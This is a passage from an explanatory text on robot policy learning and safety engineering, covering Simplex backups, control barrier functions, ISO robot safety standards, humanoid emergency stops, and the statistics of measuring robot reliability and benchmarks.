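**Labeling actions.** The program uses these estimates to work out whether a stretch of *N* steps went better or worse than expected. In simplified form, with *L* as the maximum length of the task in steps, this "advantage" is:

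$$A = V_{t+N} - V_t - \frac{N}{L}$$

Suppose *L* is 1,000 and the robot is reaching for the cup with an estimated 400 steps to go, so *V* is −0.40. Fifty steps later, it is holding the cup securely and the estimate is 300. The advantage is −0.30 + 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.05, which is positive because the estimate fell by 100 in only 50 steps. If the cup had slipped and rolled away, raising the estimate to 600, the advantage would have been −0.25.

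The policy then trains on all the data, with an extra input that marks each action as good or bad. When the robot is operating, the program sets this input to "good". This training lets the policy learn from failed attempts, whereas methods that copy only the best actions discard much of that data.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the amount of work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These are the company's own results, and a single long run is weaker evidence of reliability than a mean time between interventions (MTBI) measured over many runs. Halving the failure rate is a substantial gain, but a monitor still has to catch the remaining failures.

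Jadhav and colleagues list a later system of this kind, *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to data from a fleet of robots. Failures can also help developers clean up their training data. Agia's method CUPID estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's chance of success, so that developers can remove those that lower it. Policies trained on the remaining demonstrations did significantly better when the original demonstrations varied in quality.

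Learning from failures makes monitoring harder because each round of training changes the policy's internal numbers and typical motions, and a threshold set on the old version may no longer fit. RECAP's progress estimator can serve as a failure detector, and it is retrained with the policy in each round. Developers who use a separate monitor have to collect new successful attempts and recalibrate it after every update.

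## Safety systems that work without the AI model

Learned runtime monitors miss some failures, so engineers also protect people near a robot with systems that still work when the model and its monitor are both wrong. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is the best-known example of a machine without enough of this protection.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, causing serious injuries and deaths. According to Feitelson, hospitals in the US and Canada had only 11 of the machines. The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a weak electron beam, or produce X-rays by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path, so the strong beam was dangerous if the turntable was in the wrong position.

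In two of the Therac-25 overdoses, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator had selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The program had already begun setting up the beam and missed part of the correction, so the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) points out that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same bug. Its hardware interlocks (independent circuits and mechanical devices) limited the harm the bug could do, but the Therac-25's designers relied on software instead.

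Fixing the bug did not make the machine safe, because the last overdose came from another bug. A counter returned to zero after every 256 steps, which made the program skip a check. Leveson and Turner warn that in complex software "there will always be another bug". The manufacturer eventually added a circuit that measured the radiation and shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this as protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, because the circuit works whatever the cause.

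Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that designers of medical devices, aircraft and weapons still often replaced hardware protection with software thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents. An independent interlock also helps when the software's requirements are wrong, which Leveson considers the usual cause of software-related accidents. But it helps only if its designers thought of the hazard.

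### A simple system that can overrule a complex one

A simple system that engineers can verify should be able to overrule a complex one that they can't. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates this principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that has been proven correct and a fast one that hasn't. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not change them, and a small checker tests whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final result is always correct even when the fast program fails.

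A robot's safety system can't check commands in the same way, because nobody can say in advance which command is correct. It can check something easier, which is whether the robot would still be able to reach safety after carrying out the command. This is the basis of the Simplex design, which has three main parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, such as a policy;
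- a simple backup controller that can bring the machine to a safe state;
- a monitor that switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer save it.

The high-performance controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The plane dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the plane recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

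The backup should work differently from the controller it replaces. Identical copies protect against a broken chip, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that they share any design fault, a common problem with learned components. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of a better arrangement. Its normal controller runs new, complex software, while its second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the plane within conditions that the older control laws can handle.

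Engineers can use a safety system that works without the AI model even if nobody has verified the model's policy, and they don't have to repeat the safety analysis each time developers retrain the policy. A learned monitor, by contrast, must be recalibrated after every update. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of the independent safety system as limiting the learned controller's authority, so that the controller acts only while the conditions for safety hold.

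The backup also needs protection from the software it overrules. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that runs neural networks under Linux on one part of a chip and puts the sensors, motors, monitor and backup controller on another, isolated part. A crash, a cyberattack or a late output on the Linux side can then trigger the backup but not disable it. The design prevented faults in the learned controller from causing failures on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. The researchers caution that switching back and forth between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable, so the monitor needs a margin before it returns control to the network.

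### Braking before a wall

Suppose a wheeled robot carrying a cup approaches a wall at 1 meter a second, and its brakes can slow it by 2 meters per second squared. From speed *v* with braking *b*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop, here 0.25 meters. The robot is safe as long as its distance *d* from the wall satisfies:

$$d - \frac{v^2}{2b} \ge 0$$

A system can leave the set of safe states before it crashes. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which is already outside that set because it can't stop in time.

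A Simplex monitor checks each command by calculating where it would leave the robot. If the policy issues a command every 0.1 seconds, the robot moves 10 centimeters per command. When the robot is 40 centimeters from the wall, the next command would leave it 30 centimeters away, where it could still stop in time, so the monitor accepts the command. The following command would leave it 20 centimeters away, too close to stop in time, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes. The robot stops 5 centimeters from the wall.

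Such a late, hard stop could spill the cup. A control barrier function slows the robot gradually instead. Engineers choose a function *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the condition and the optimization that enforces it. In a common form, with *x* as the robot's state and *u* as the command, it is:

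$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\,h(x)$$

The condition limits how fast the safety margin can shrink. The limit is loose far from the boundary and tightens closer to it, until at the boundary the margin cannot shrink at all. The program then picks the permitted command closest to the policy's command, so a command that is already safe passes through unchanged.

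For the robot and the wall, let *h* be the distance minus 5 centimeters, *γ* be 2 per second and *u* be the speed towards the wall. The condition then becomes *u* ≤ 2*h*. If the policy keeps commanding 1 meter a second, the results are:

| Distance to wall | Margin *h* | Highest permitted speed | Robot's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 m | 1.00 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.55 m | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
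| 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

The robot begins to slow at 55 centimeters instead of 30. It brakes hardest at the start, at *γ* times its speed, or 2 meters per second squared, which is the most its brakes can deliver. With a *γ* of 4, the filter would require more braking than that. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, in which no command satisfies both the safety condition and the motors' limits.

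### How the guarantees fail

The mathematics guarantees safety only if the robot's brakes and sensors perform as the equations assume. If the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only 1 meter per second squared, the Simplex monitor still triggers braking 30 centimeters from the wall, and the robot hits it at 0.63 meters per second. If the brakes work but the robot is 10 centimeters closer to the wall than its sensors indicate, it hits at 0.45 meters per second. A large enough buffer prevents both collisions, but it makes the robot slow down earlier every time.

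A safety system can't protect against a hazard its designers didn't encode, however large its buffer. The formula contains only the distance to the wall, so the system won't react to a child standing between the robot and the wall. Two protections can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. The system may have to let the aircraft cross the boundary to avoid the crash.

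*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a barrier filter on a more realistic task. The filter adjusted commands from the AI model π0.5 to keep a simulated arm away from an object it was not supposed to touch. It enclosed the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and the object in a sixth, and tracked the object's movement with a camera. Across six kinds of object motion, including a stationary case, the filter reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the share completed without a collision from 29.4% to 50.4%. On a physical arm, contacts fell from 11 in 16 attempts to 3 in 16. If the filter had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

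These are large improvements, but a person could not rely on a filter that still allows a collision in more than a quarter of attempts. Agarwal explains why the theoretical guarantee does not apply. The camera only estimates the hazard's shape and position, the hazard can move between updates, and the upper arm and elbow have no protection. When the program finds no safe command, it carries out the policy's original one. A Simplex backup would be better because it would at least try to stop the arm. The filter also relies on another AI model to name the hazard at the start, so it is not fully independent of AI.

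### Rated safety functions

Industrial robots protect people with safety functions, separately engineered protections such as an emergency stop or a speed limit. The international standard ISO 13849-1 rates them by performance level, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, meaning a failure that leaves the function unable to protect anyone. The last column applies these ranges to 1,000 robots that each run for 2,000 hours a year:

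| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected per year in 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 20 to 200 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 6 to 20 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 6 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 to 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 to 0.2 |

A dangerous failure in a safety system, such as a broken emergency stop, leads to injury only if someone needs the system before a self-test or an inspection reveals the fault.

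The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the main standard for industrial robots, generally required performance level d and a design in which no single fault disables the protection. Designers usually achieve this with two channels that check each other. Pressing an emergency stop opens two separate circuits, either of which can cut the motors' power.

Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, and a daily test finds any fault. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail on the same day is about 6 in 100 million, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would be better than level e. But if 2% of failures affect both channels, for example because water gets into the shared housing, these failures alone occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the function falls to level d. Shared causes therefore matter far more than the quality of each channel, which is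 why two copies of the same neural network add little protection.

Leveson is skeptical of such probabilities for systems that contain software. For every software-related accident Leveson had investigated or read about over 30 years, decision makers had used a risk assessment to rule the accident out. The calculations usually covered parts that wear out and omitted mistakes in the requirements, because nobody could estimate the probability of those mistakes. The objection is weaker for a simple emergency stop, whose parts have known failure rates, than for a camera system that must recognize people.

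### Limits on force and distance

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for companies that install robots in workplaces, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* explains that the new Part 1 divides robots into two classes with different safety requirements and specifies how to test the maximum force of a Class I arm. Part 1 also adds cybersecurity requirements. IDEC, which sells safety equipment, notes that a binding annex now specifies the performance required of safety functions.

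The new edition also includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Its two main ways to protect someone near a moving robot are limiting the force of any contact and stopping the robot before contact.

The force limits depend on the part of the body. ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to press with up to 140 newtons on a hand or the chest, but only 65 on the face. The limit for the hand doubles for a brief impact, but the specification permits no such impact to the face. In the experiments with frozen cameras, a simulated arm often kept pressing with more than 100 newtons, which could be acceptable on a hand but not on a face. There are also limits on pressure, since the same force does more damage through the tip of a screwdriver than through a padded gripper. An arm that meets the force limit can therefore still be unsafe if it is holding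 a knife.

The other method, speed and separation monitoring, requires a minimum distance between the robot and the nearest person. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 meters a second while the robot moves towards the person at 1 meter a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to detect the person and begin braking, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The values for *C* and *Z*d are also assumptions, chosen for illustration. The last column shows what happens if the stop has to wait an extra 300 milliseconds for an AI model:

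| Term | Meaning | Direct stop | Stop after 300 ms more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*h | Person's movement until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| *S*r | Robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| *S*s | Robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| *C* | Allowance for a reaching arm | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| *Z*d | Uncertainty in the person's position | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
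| *Z*r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | About 0 | About 0 |
| *S*p | Minimum distance | 1.14 m | 1.92 m |

Waiting for the AI model delays the stop by 0.3 seconds. The robot and the person approach each other at 2.6 meters a second, so the robot has to keep an extra 78 centimeters away. If the stop had to wait the 18.56 seconds that GPT-6 Astra took per computation in Nvidia's test, the robot would have to keep more than 48 meters away.

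The calculation must use the longest possible delay, not the average. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that designers must include the worst-case computing time and the effects of hardware faults to reach a required performance level. Neural networks do badly on worst-case delay. Nesti and colleagues note that graphics processors and their software keep the average delay low but let individual delays vary widely.

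### Emergency stops for robots that balance

Cutting the power is a good emergency stop for an arm bolted to a table, because brakes in the joints hold it in place, but a two-legged robot needs power to stand. Some now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms). In a Wall Street Journal report, a safety engineer warned that a humanoid that loses power can fall and crush someone. If a stiff body 1.7 meters tall topples like a pole, its top is moving at about 7 meters a second when it hits the floor. The robot's stopping distance therefore has to include how far it can reach when it falls, even if it is standing still.

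Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once, stopping under control and then cutting the power, and stopping under control with the power left on. A walking robot usually needs one of the controlled stops, such as kneeling or sitting down before the motors switch off. But a controlled stop works only if the motors, sensors and balance program still function, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop.

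Manufacturers reduce the danger of a falling robot in different ways. Neura Robotics told the Journal that its 176-pound humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee, and if that fails, collapses onto itself instead of toppling sideways. Dexmate replaces the legs with a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the center of mass low. Agility's robots work behind a barrier at an auto-parts factory. A wheeled base or a barrier is easier to verify than a controlled collapse, because neither depends on a program working correctly during a fall.

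Existing standards don't fully cover robots that could become unstable without power. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. By June 2026, ISO had sent a committee draft to its members for comment, with further drafts and votes to come. ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028, and DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version as in preparation.

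Even then, ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It will not cover homes or remote-controlled robots, and a separate Part 2 will cover installation. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months of October 2026, before the standard is due.

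### Where robots have injured people

Humanoid makers told The Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injury or death caused by one of their robots, although one humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China. The lack of known serious injuries is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids are at work and some of those are behind barriers.

Larry Layne, a researcher at the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them. In most cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen found 77 robot accidents in US employers' severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents involving stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while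 the 23 involving mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures.

These figures don't give a risk per robot, because neither count includes the hours people spent near the machines. They do show that a fence protects passers-by better than it protects a technician who has to go inside. During maintenance, the most important protection is often a lock that keeps the power off, which no AI model or barrier function can replace.

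### AI inside the safety function

Conventional safety sensors provide little information. A laser scanner can detect that something is two meters away, but not whether it is a person or a cart. Supporters of AI in safety functions argue that robots in busy places need to distinguish between them. An executive at Nvidia, which announced a safety system for humanoids in 2026, told The Wall Street Journal that a robot's safety and working systems must frequently exchange detailed information so that the robot stops when conditions are dangerous and otherwise keeps working.

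If the object approaching the robot is a cart moving at 0.5 meters a second, the minimum distance under the separation formula falls from 1.14 meters to 0.70 in the example, and the robot can work for longer before it stops. But if the AI mistakes a person for a cart, the robot starts to brake 44 centimeters too late.

The main objection to using a neural network in a safety system is that there is no accepted way to show that the network meets a performance level. Its errors don't come from random wear, so component failure rates don't predict them. Testing alone would require about three million hours without a dangerous failure to support a rate below one per million hours, and the count would restart after each update. The network could still fail in a scene unlike those tested. If the safety system and the policy use the same camera, a single frozen image could cause both to fail.

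A reasonable compromise is to let AI make the robot more cautious but never less. A model that recognizes a child may slow or stop the robot earlier, while a rated sensor and a simple circuit can still stop it whatever the model's output. A mistake by the model can then waste time without reducing this protection. This works well for an arm or a wheeled robot, but less well for a walking robot, because stopping unnecessarily can itself be a risk. It also gives up the extra working time in the cart example, since using AI to shorten the distance makes the AI part of the safety function.

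From January 20, 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning, whereas manufacturers can certify many other machines themselves. The wording leaves it unclear whether this requirement covers networks that stop learning before sale. The EU's AI Act also sets requirements for high-risk AI, including some safety components, but lawmakers have been revising when those requirements start and how they apply to machinery.

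The US has no federal workplace safety standard specifically for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies on general rules, such as those on machine guards and on locking off power during maintenance, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards. ANSI R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218, adds a third part for companies that use robots. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or local rule makes it binding.

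## Measuring how reliable a robot is

A rated safety function has a specified probability of dangerous failure per hour, while the usual measure for a policy is its success rate, the share of attempts at a task that meet a stated definition of success. That definition can affect the success rate as much as the robot does. One test may allow 30 seconds and another ten minutes, and many still count an attempt as a success if the robot broke a plate along the way.

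Retries also make a large difference to a robot's measured success rate. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes robots that reached a 99% success rate at precise jobs when allowed up to eight attempts at each subtask. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them would reach 99% within eight. Such a score is fair for a graphics card, which the robot can pull out and insert again, but would be misleading for a cup, which may break the first time the robot drops it.

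### Long tasks and long shifts

Small failure rates compound over a long task. If a task has 100 independent steps and the robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it completes the whole task only 37% of the time. A 99.9% success rate per step raises the completion rate to 90%, and 99.99% raises it to 99%.

A warehouse robot that makes 8,000 grasps a day with a 99% success rate will miss about 80 of them. If it notices each miss and a second try is just as likely to work, it will fail twice in a row less than once a day on average. The usefulness of a 99% success rate therefore depends on whether the robot can detect its failures and how serious they are.

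### How many trials a claim needs

If a robot puts the cup on the shelf in ten out of ten trials, we can say with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is above about 74%. A robot with a true success rate of 74% would also succeed in all ten trials about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

The same reasoning gives the number of trials needed to support a claim. If *R* is the required reliability and *C* the confidence, the robot must complete *n* trials without a failure, where

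$$R^n = 1 - C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Rounded up, the results are:

| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials without failure, 90% confidence | Trials without failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

If a robot completes *n* trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

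The team has to fix the number of trials in advance. A robot with a true success rate of 90% has a 5% chance of passing the 29-trial test. If the team may restart the test after each failure, up to 20 attempts in all, that chance rises to 62%. A fairer way to allow for bad luck is to plan a longer test that permits one failure. Demonstrating 99% reliability at 95% confidence then takes 473 trials instead of 299.

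Measuring one policy's success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials. Detecting a five-point difference between two policies takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials if each trial is recorded only as a success or failure. Few developers run this many. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on robot policies and found that most used 10 to 20 trials per condition. None of the papers gave a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the results.

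In an example from NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, a 90% success rate over 70 attempts is consistent with a true rate between 80.5% and 95.9%. Over 1,030 attempts, the range narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%.

Physical trials are slow because a person usually has to reset the scene and the robot after each one. Understanding Robots reports that the startup Pantograph took a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. At that pace, the 2,995 trials needed to claim 99.9% reliability would take four weeks.

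### When trials are not independent

These formulas assume that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions the robot will meet at work. Trials in a laboratory often aren't. If a robot picks 20 objects from one bin, the same lighting, camera position and pile of objects affect all 20 picks. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

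Here *m* is the number of picks in each run and ρ is the correlation between picks in the same run. With ten runs of 20 picks and a correlation of 0.2, the 200 picks carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. If none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 7%, compared with 1.5% if all 200 picks were independent.

A shared condition can have a large effect on results. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, moving the camera and the bin from the same side of the robot to opposite sides changed one policy's completion rate by 22 points, more than the gap between the two best policies. The tests therefore switched between policies in random order on the same equipment, and the operator did not know which one was running.

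Repeating a test under the same conditions cannot establish how reliable a robot is under different ones. A thousand successes under one lamp are weak evidence that the robot will succeed under another, because policies can be very sensitive to changes in lighting. Even the repeated trials aren't identical, since the gripper is more worn at the thousandth grasp than at the first.

### One hour without a fresh start

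In most tests, a person puts everything back in its place before each attempt. At work, the robot starts the next task from wherever the last one left it, so small errors can build up. *Habilis-β* (2026), from the company Tommoro Robotics, describes a test that runs for an hour without routine resets and measures two things:

$$\text{tasks per hour} = \frac{N_{\text{completed}}}{T/3600}, \qquad \text{MTBI} = \frac{T}{K}$$

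*T* is the length of the run in seconds and *K* is the number of interventions. An intervention occurs when the robot exceeds the time limit for a task or when the operator has to stop it. MTBI is the mean time between interventions.

The robot was a two-armed humanoid that took one object from each of two bins and dropped both into a box moving along a conveyor. The bins started full, with more than 100 objects in random piles. Staff shuffled the objects after five interventions in a row, and refilled the bins if they were nearly empty and the robot had failed three times in a row. The results for Tommoro's own policy, also called Habilis-β, and two others were:

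| Policy | Training recordings | Tasks per hour | MTBI | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habilis-β | Continuous | 124 | 137.4 s | 82.7% |
| π0.5 | Continuous | 79 | 94.6 s | 67.5% |
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 19 | 46.1 s | 19.6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Continuous | 63 | 78.2 s | 57.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Ordinary | 33 | 53.7 s | 33.0% |

Ordinary recordings end when the task succeeds. In the continuous ones, a person repeated the task without resetting the scene, so the policy also learned from untidy starting positions. The policies trained on continuous recordings also learned from recordings of people using the robot with no set task. Changing only the data quadrupled π0.5's output, which accounts for more than half of the gap between the original π0.5 and Habilis-β.

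Habilis-β's advantage over the retrained π0.5 is less certain. Habilis-β's MTBI of 137.4 seconds corresponds to 26 interventions in the hour, and π0.5's 94.6 seconds corresponds to 38. If both policies needed help equally often, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The difference in success rates is harder to explain by chance, although each policy had only one run.

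MTBI also depends on the time limit. In a simulated version of the test, the limit was 15 seconds on two tasks and 30 on a third, an average of 20. GR00T N1.5 trained on ordinary recordings completed only 0.5% of its attempts, yet its average MTBI was 20.4 seconds because each failure took that long to register. MTBI figures are comparable only if the tests used the same task and rules.

Speed can lower MTBI as well. When Tommoro trained the simulated Habilis-β on demonstrations with the slow parts compressed, output rose from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks an hour, but MTBI fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds. The faster robot was no more likely to fail a given attempt, since its success rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%, but it made more attempts per hour and so had more chances to fail. A factory that pays for each completed task might prefer the faster version, while a factory with one technician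 for 20 robots might prefer the slower one.

Even in the best physical result, a person had to help every 2.3 minutes on average. An hour is also too short to demonstrate much reliability. If interventions occur at a constant rate, an hour without any would show, with 95% confidence, only that the MTBI is above about 20 minutes. The test also didn't vary the robot, the task or the site, or last long enough for parts to wear out.

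### GEN-1's long streaks

Generalist, a Californian startup, reported much longer runs in April 2026 for a model called GEN-1. According to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), the company trained it on half a million hours of human activity recorded with wearable devices, and then on about one hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1's average success rate was 99%, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 19% for models trained on the robot data alone. It assembled a box in 12.1 seconds, while earlier models took about 34 seconds.

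Generalist also published the number of repetitions in a row. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule, on the assumption that every repetition was a success and that the trials were independent:

| Task | Repetitions in a row | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% |
| Packing phones | More than 100 | 3% |
| Folding boxes | More than 200 | 1.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | More than 200 | 1.5% |
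| Packing blocks | More than 1,800 | 0.17% |

A robot that fails one attempt in 100 would have about a one in 70 million chance of reaching the streak of 1,800. So either GEN-1 packs blocks far more reliably than 99%, or a failed attempt didn't end the streak unless someone had to step in. The T-shirt results are consistent with a failure rate anywhere from near zero to one in 30 shirts. If Generalist picked the best of several runs, all of these limits are too optimistic.

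These streaks are strong evidence that a learned policy can repeat one job for a long time. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a new workplace, because each involved a single task and the company reported no change of site, lighting or robot during a streak. Generalist cautions that GEN-1 can't do every task and that some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful.

The two tests don't show that GEN-1 is more reliable than Habilis-β, because a robot packing blocks on a table can take a moment longer after a failed grasp, while a box on a conveyor keeps moving. Independent tests on shared equipment would settle which is more reliable, but Understanding Robots notes that hardly any exist for the leading American robot models.

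### Timing every pick

PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard) is a test of this kind for publicly available policies. A Franka arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. People also operate the same arm by remote control, which gives a human standard that the robot's hardware can reach. All four policies in the May 2026 study learned from the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours in total.

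Arkhangelskiy records how long the robot takes to place each item, not only whether it succeeds. These times give a curve, *F*(*t*), the share of items placed within *t* seconds. If the robot loses an item for good, its time counts as infinite, so the curve never reaches 100%. An ordinary success rate is a single point on the curve, such as the share of items placed within 30 seconds.

| Operator | Average time per item, capped at 240 s | Speed relative to a person | Runs that ended in a safety stop |
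|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by remote control | 10.5 s | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 18.6% |

The best policies were about seven times slower than a person using the same robot arm. Their ranking depended on the measure. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds (51%, compared with 47% for π0.5 and 44% for ACT), while π0.5 had the highest speed relative to a person. ACT was the most likely to place an item faster than the person did. It was often quick when a pick went well but slow on average, so its curve crosses the others.

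Comparing whole curves also takes fewer trials. With 25 to 30 runs per object, it distinguished ACT from each of the two leaders, which comparing success rates within 30 or 60 seconds could not reliably do. It did not distinguish π0.5 from GR00T. Arkhangelskiy used each developer's default training settings, so better tuning could change the ranking. The tests also cover only one arm and one kind of task.

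### Benchmarks in late 2026

Playground combines results from many benchmarks into one index. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. On November 23, GPT-6.2 Astra led with odds of about 100 to 1 against π0, the best policy of October 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 was second. The leader's odds against π0 doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September.

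Such odds show which model is better but don't measure how often either succeeds. For example, a model that completes 10% of tasks will nearly always outscore one that completes 1%, even though it fails at 90% of them. On the hardest tasks of a benchmark with physical robots, the best general-purpose model fully finished one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that this share would reach about nine in ten within a year if progress continued at the pace since September, or about a quarter at the slower pace measured over two years.

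Many older benchmarks are becoming too easy, a problem known as saturation. Once several models score above 90%, telling them apart takes far more trials. A developer would need about 3,800 attempts per model to distinguish reliably between true success rates of 97% and 98%. Playground tracks the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. This is a sensible measure of progress but a low standard for a workplace, because a policy that just meets it fails one attempt in five.

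An average over different tasks can hide as much as a high score can. RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones, and the simulated tasks test generalization, memory, precision, long tasks and open-ended instructions. GPT-6 Astra briefly led in simulation because of the mix of tasks. Understanding Robots points out that adding a couple more tasks of the kind Astra performed poorly on could have put another model first. RoboDojo has since ranked general-purpose models that act as agents separately from specialized robot models.

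The newest large test, the simulated humanoid evaluation of November 2026, has the same two limits. Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which is consistent with a true success rate between about 51% and 71% on those ten tasks. The difference between Claude Fable 5.2's 43 successes and GPT-6.2 Sol's 41 could easily be chance. No model loaded any laundry and all of them navigated perfectly, so a different mix of tasks would have changed every score. A buyer learns more from a model's result on the task most like the planned job than from its overall rank.

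### Successes that break things

Most benchmarks check only where the objects end up. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, examined the top two policies from a 2025 competition in simulated household chores. The competition's score, *Q*, is the share of a task's *N* goals that are true at the end. The researchers added a stricter score, *sQ*:

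$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i, \qquad sQ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,p_i\,h_i$$

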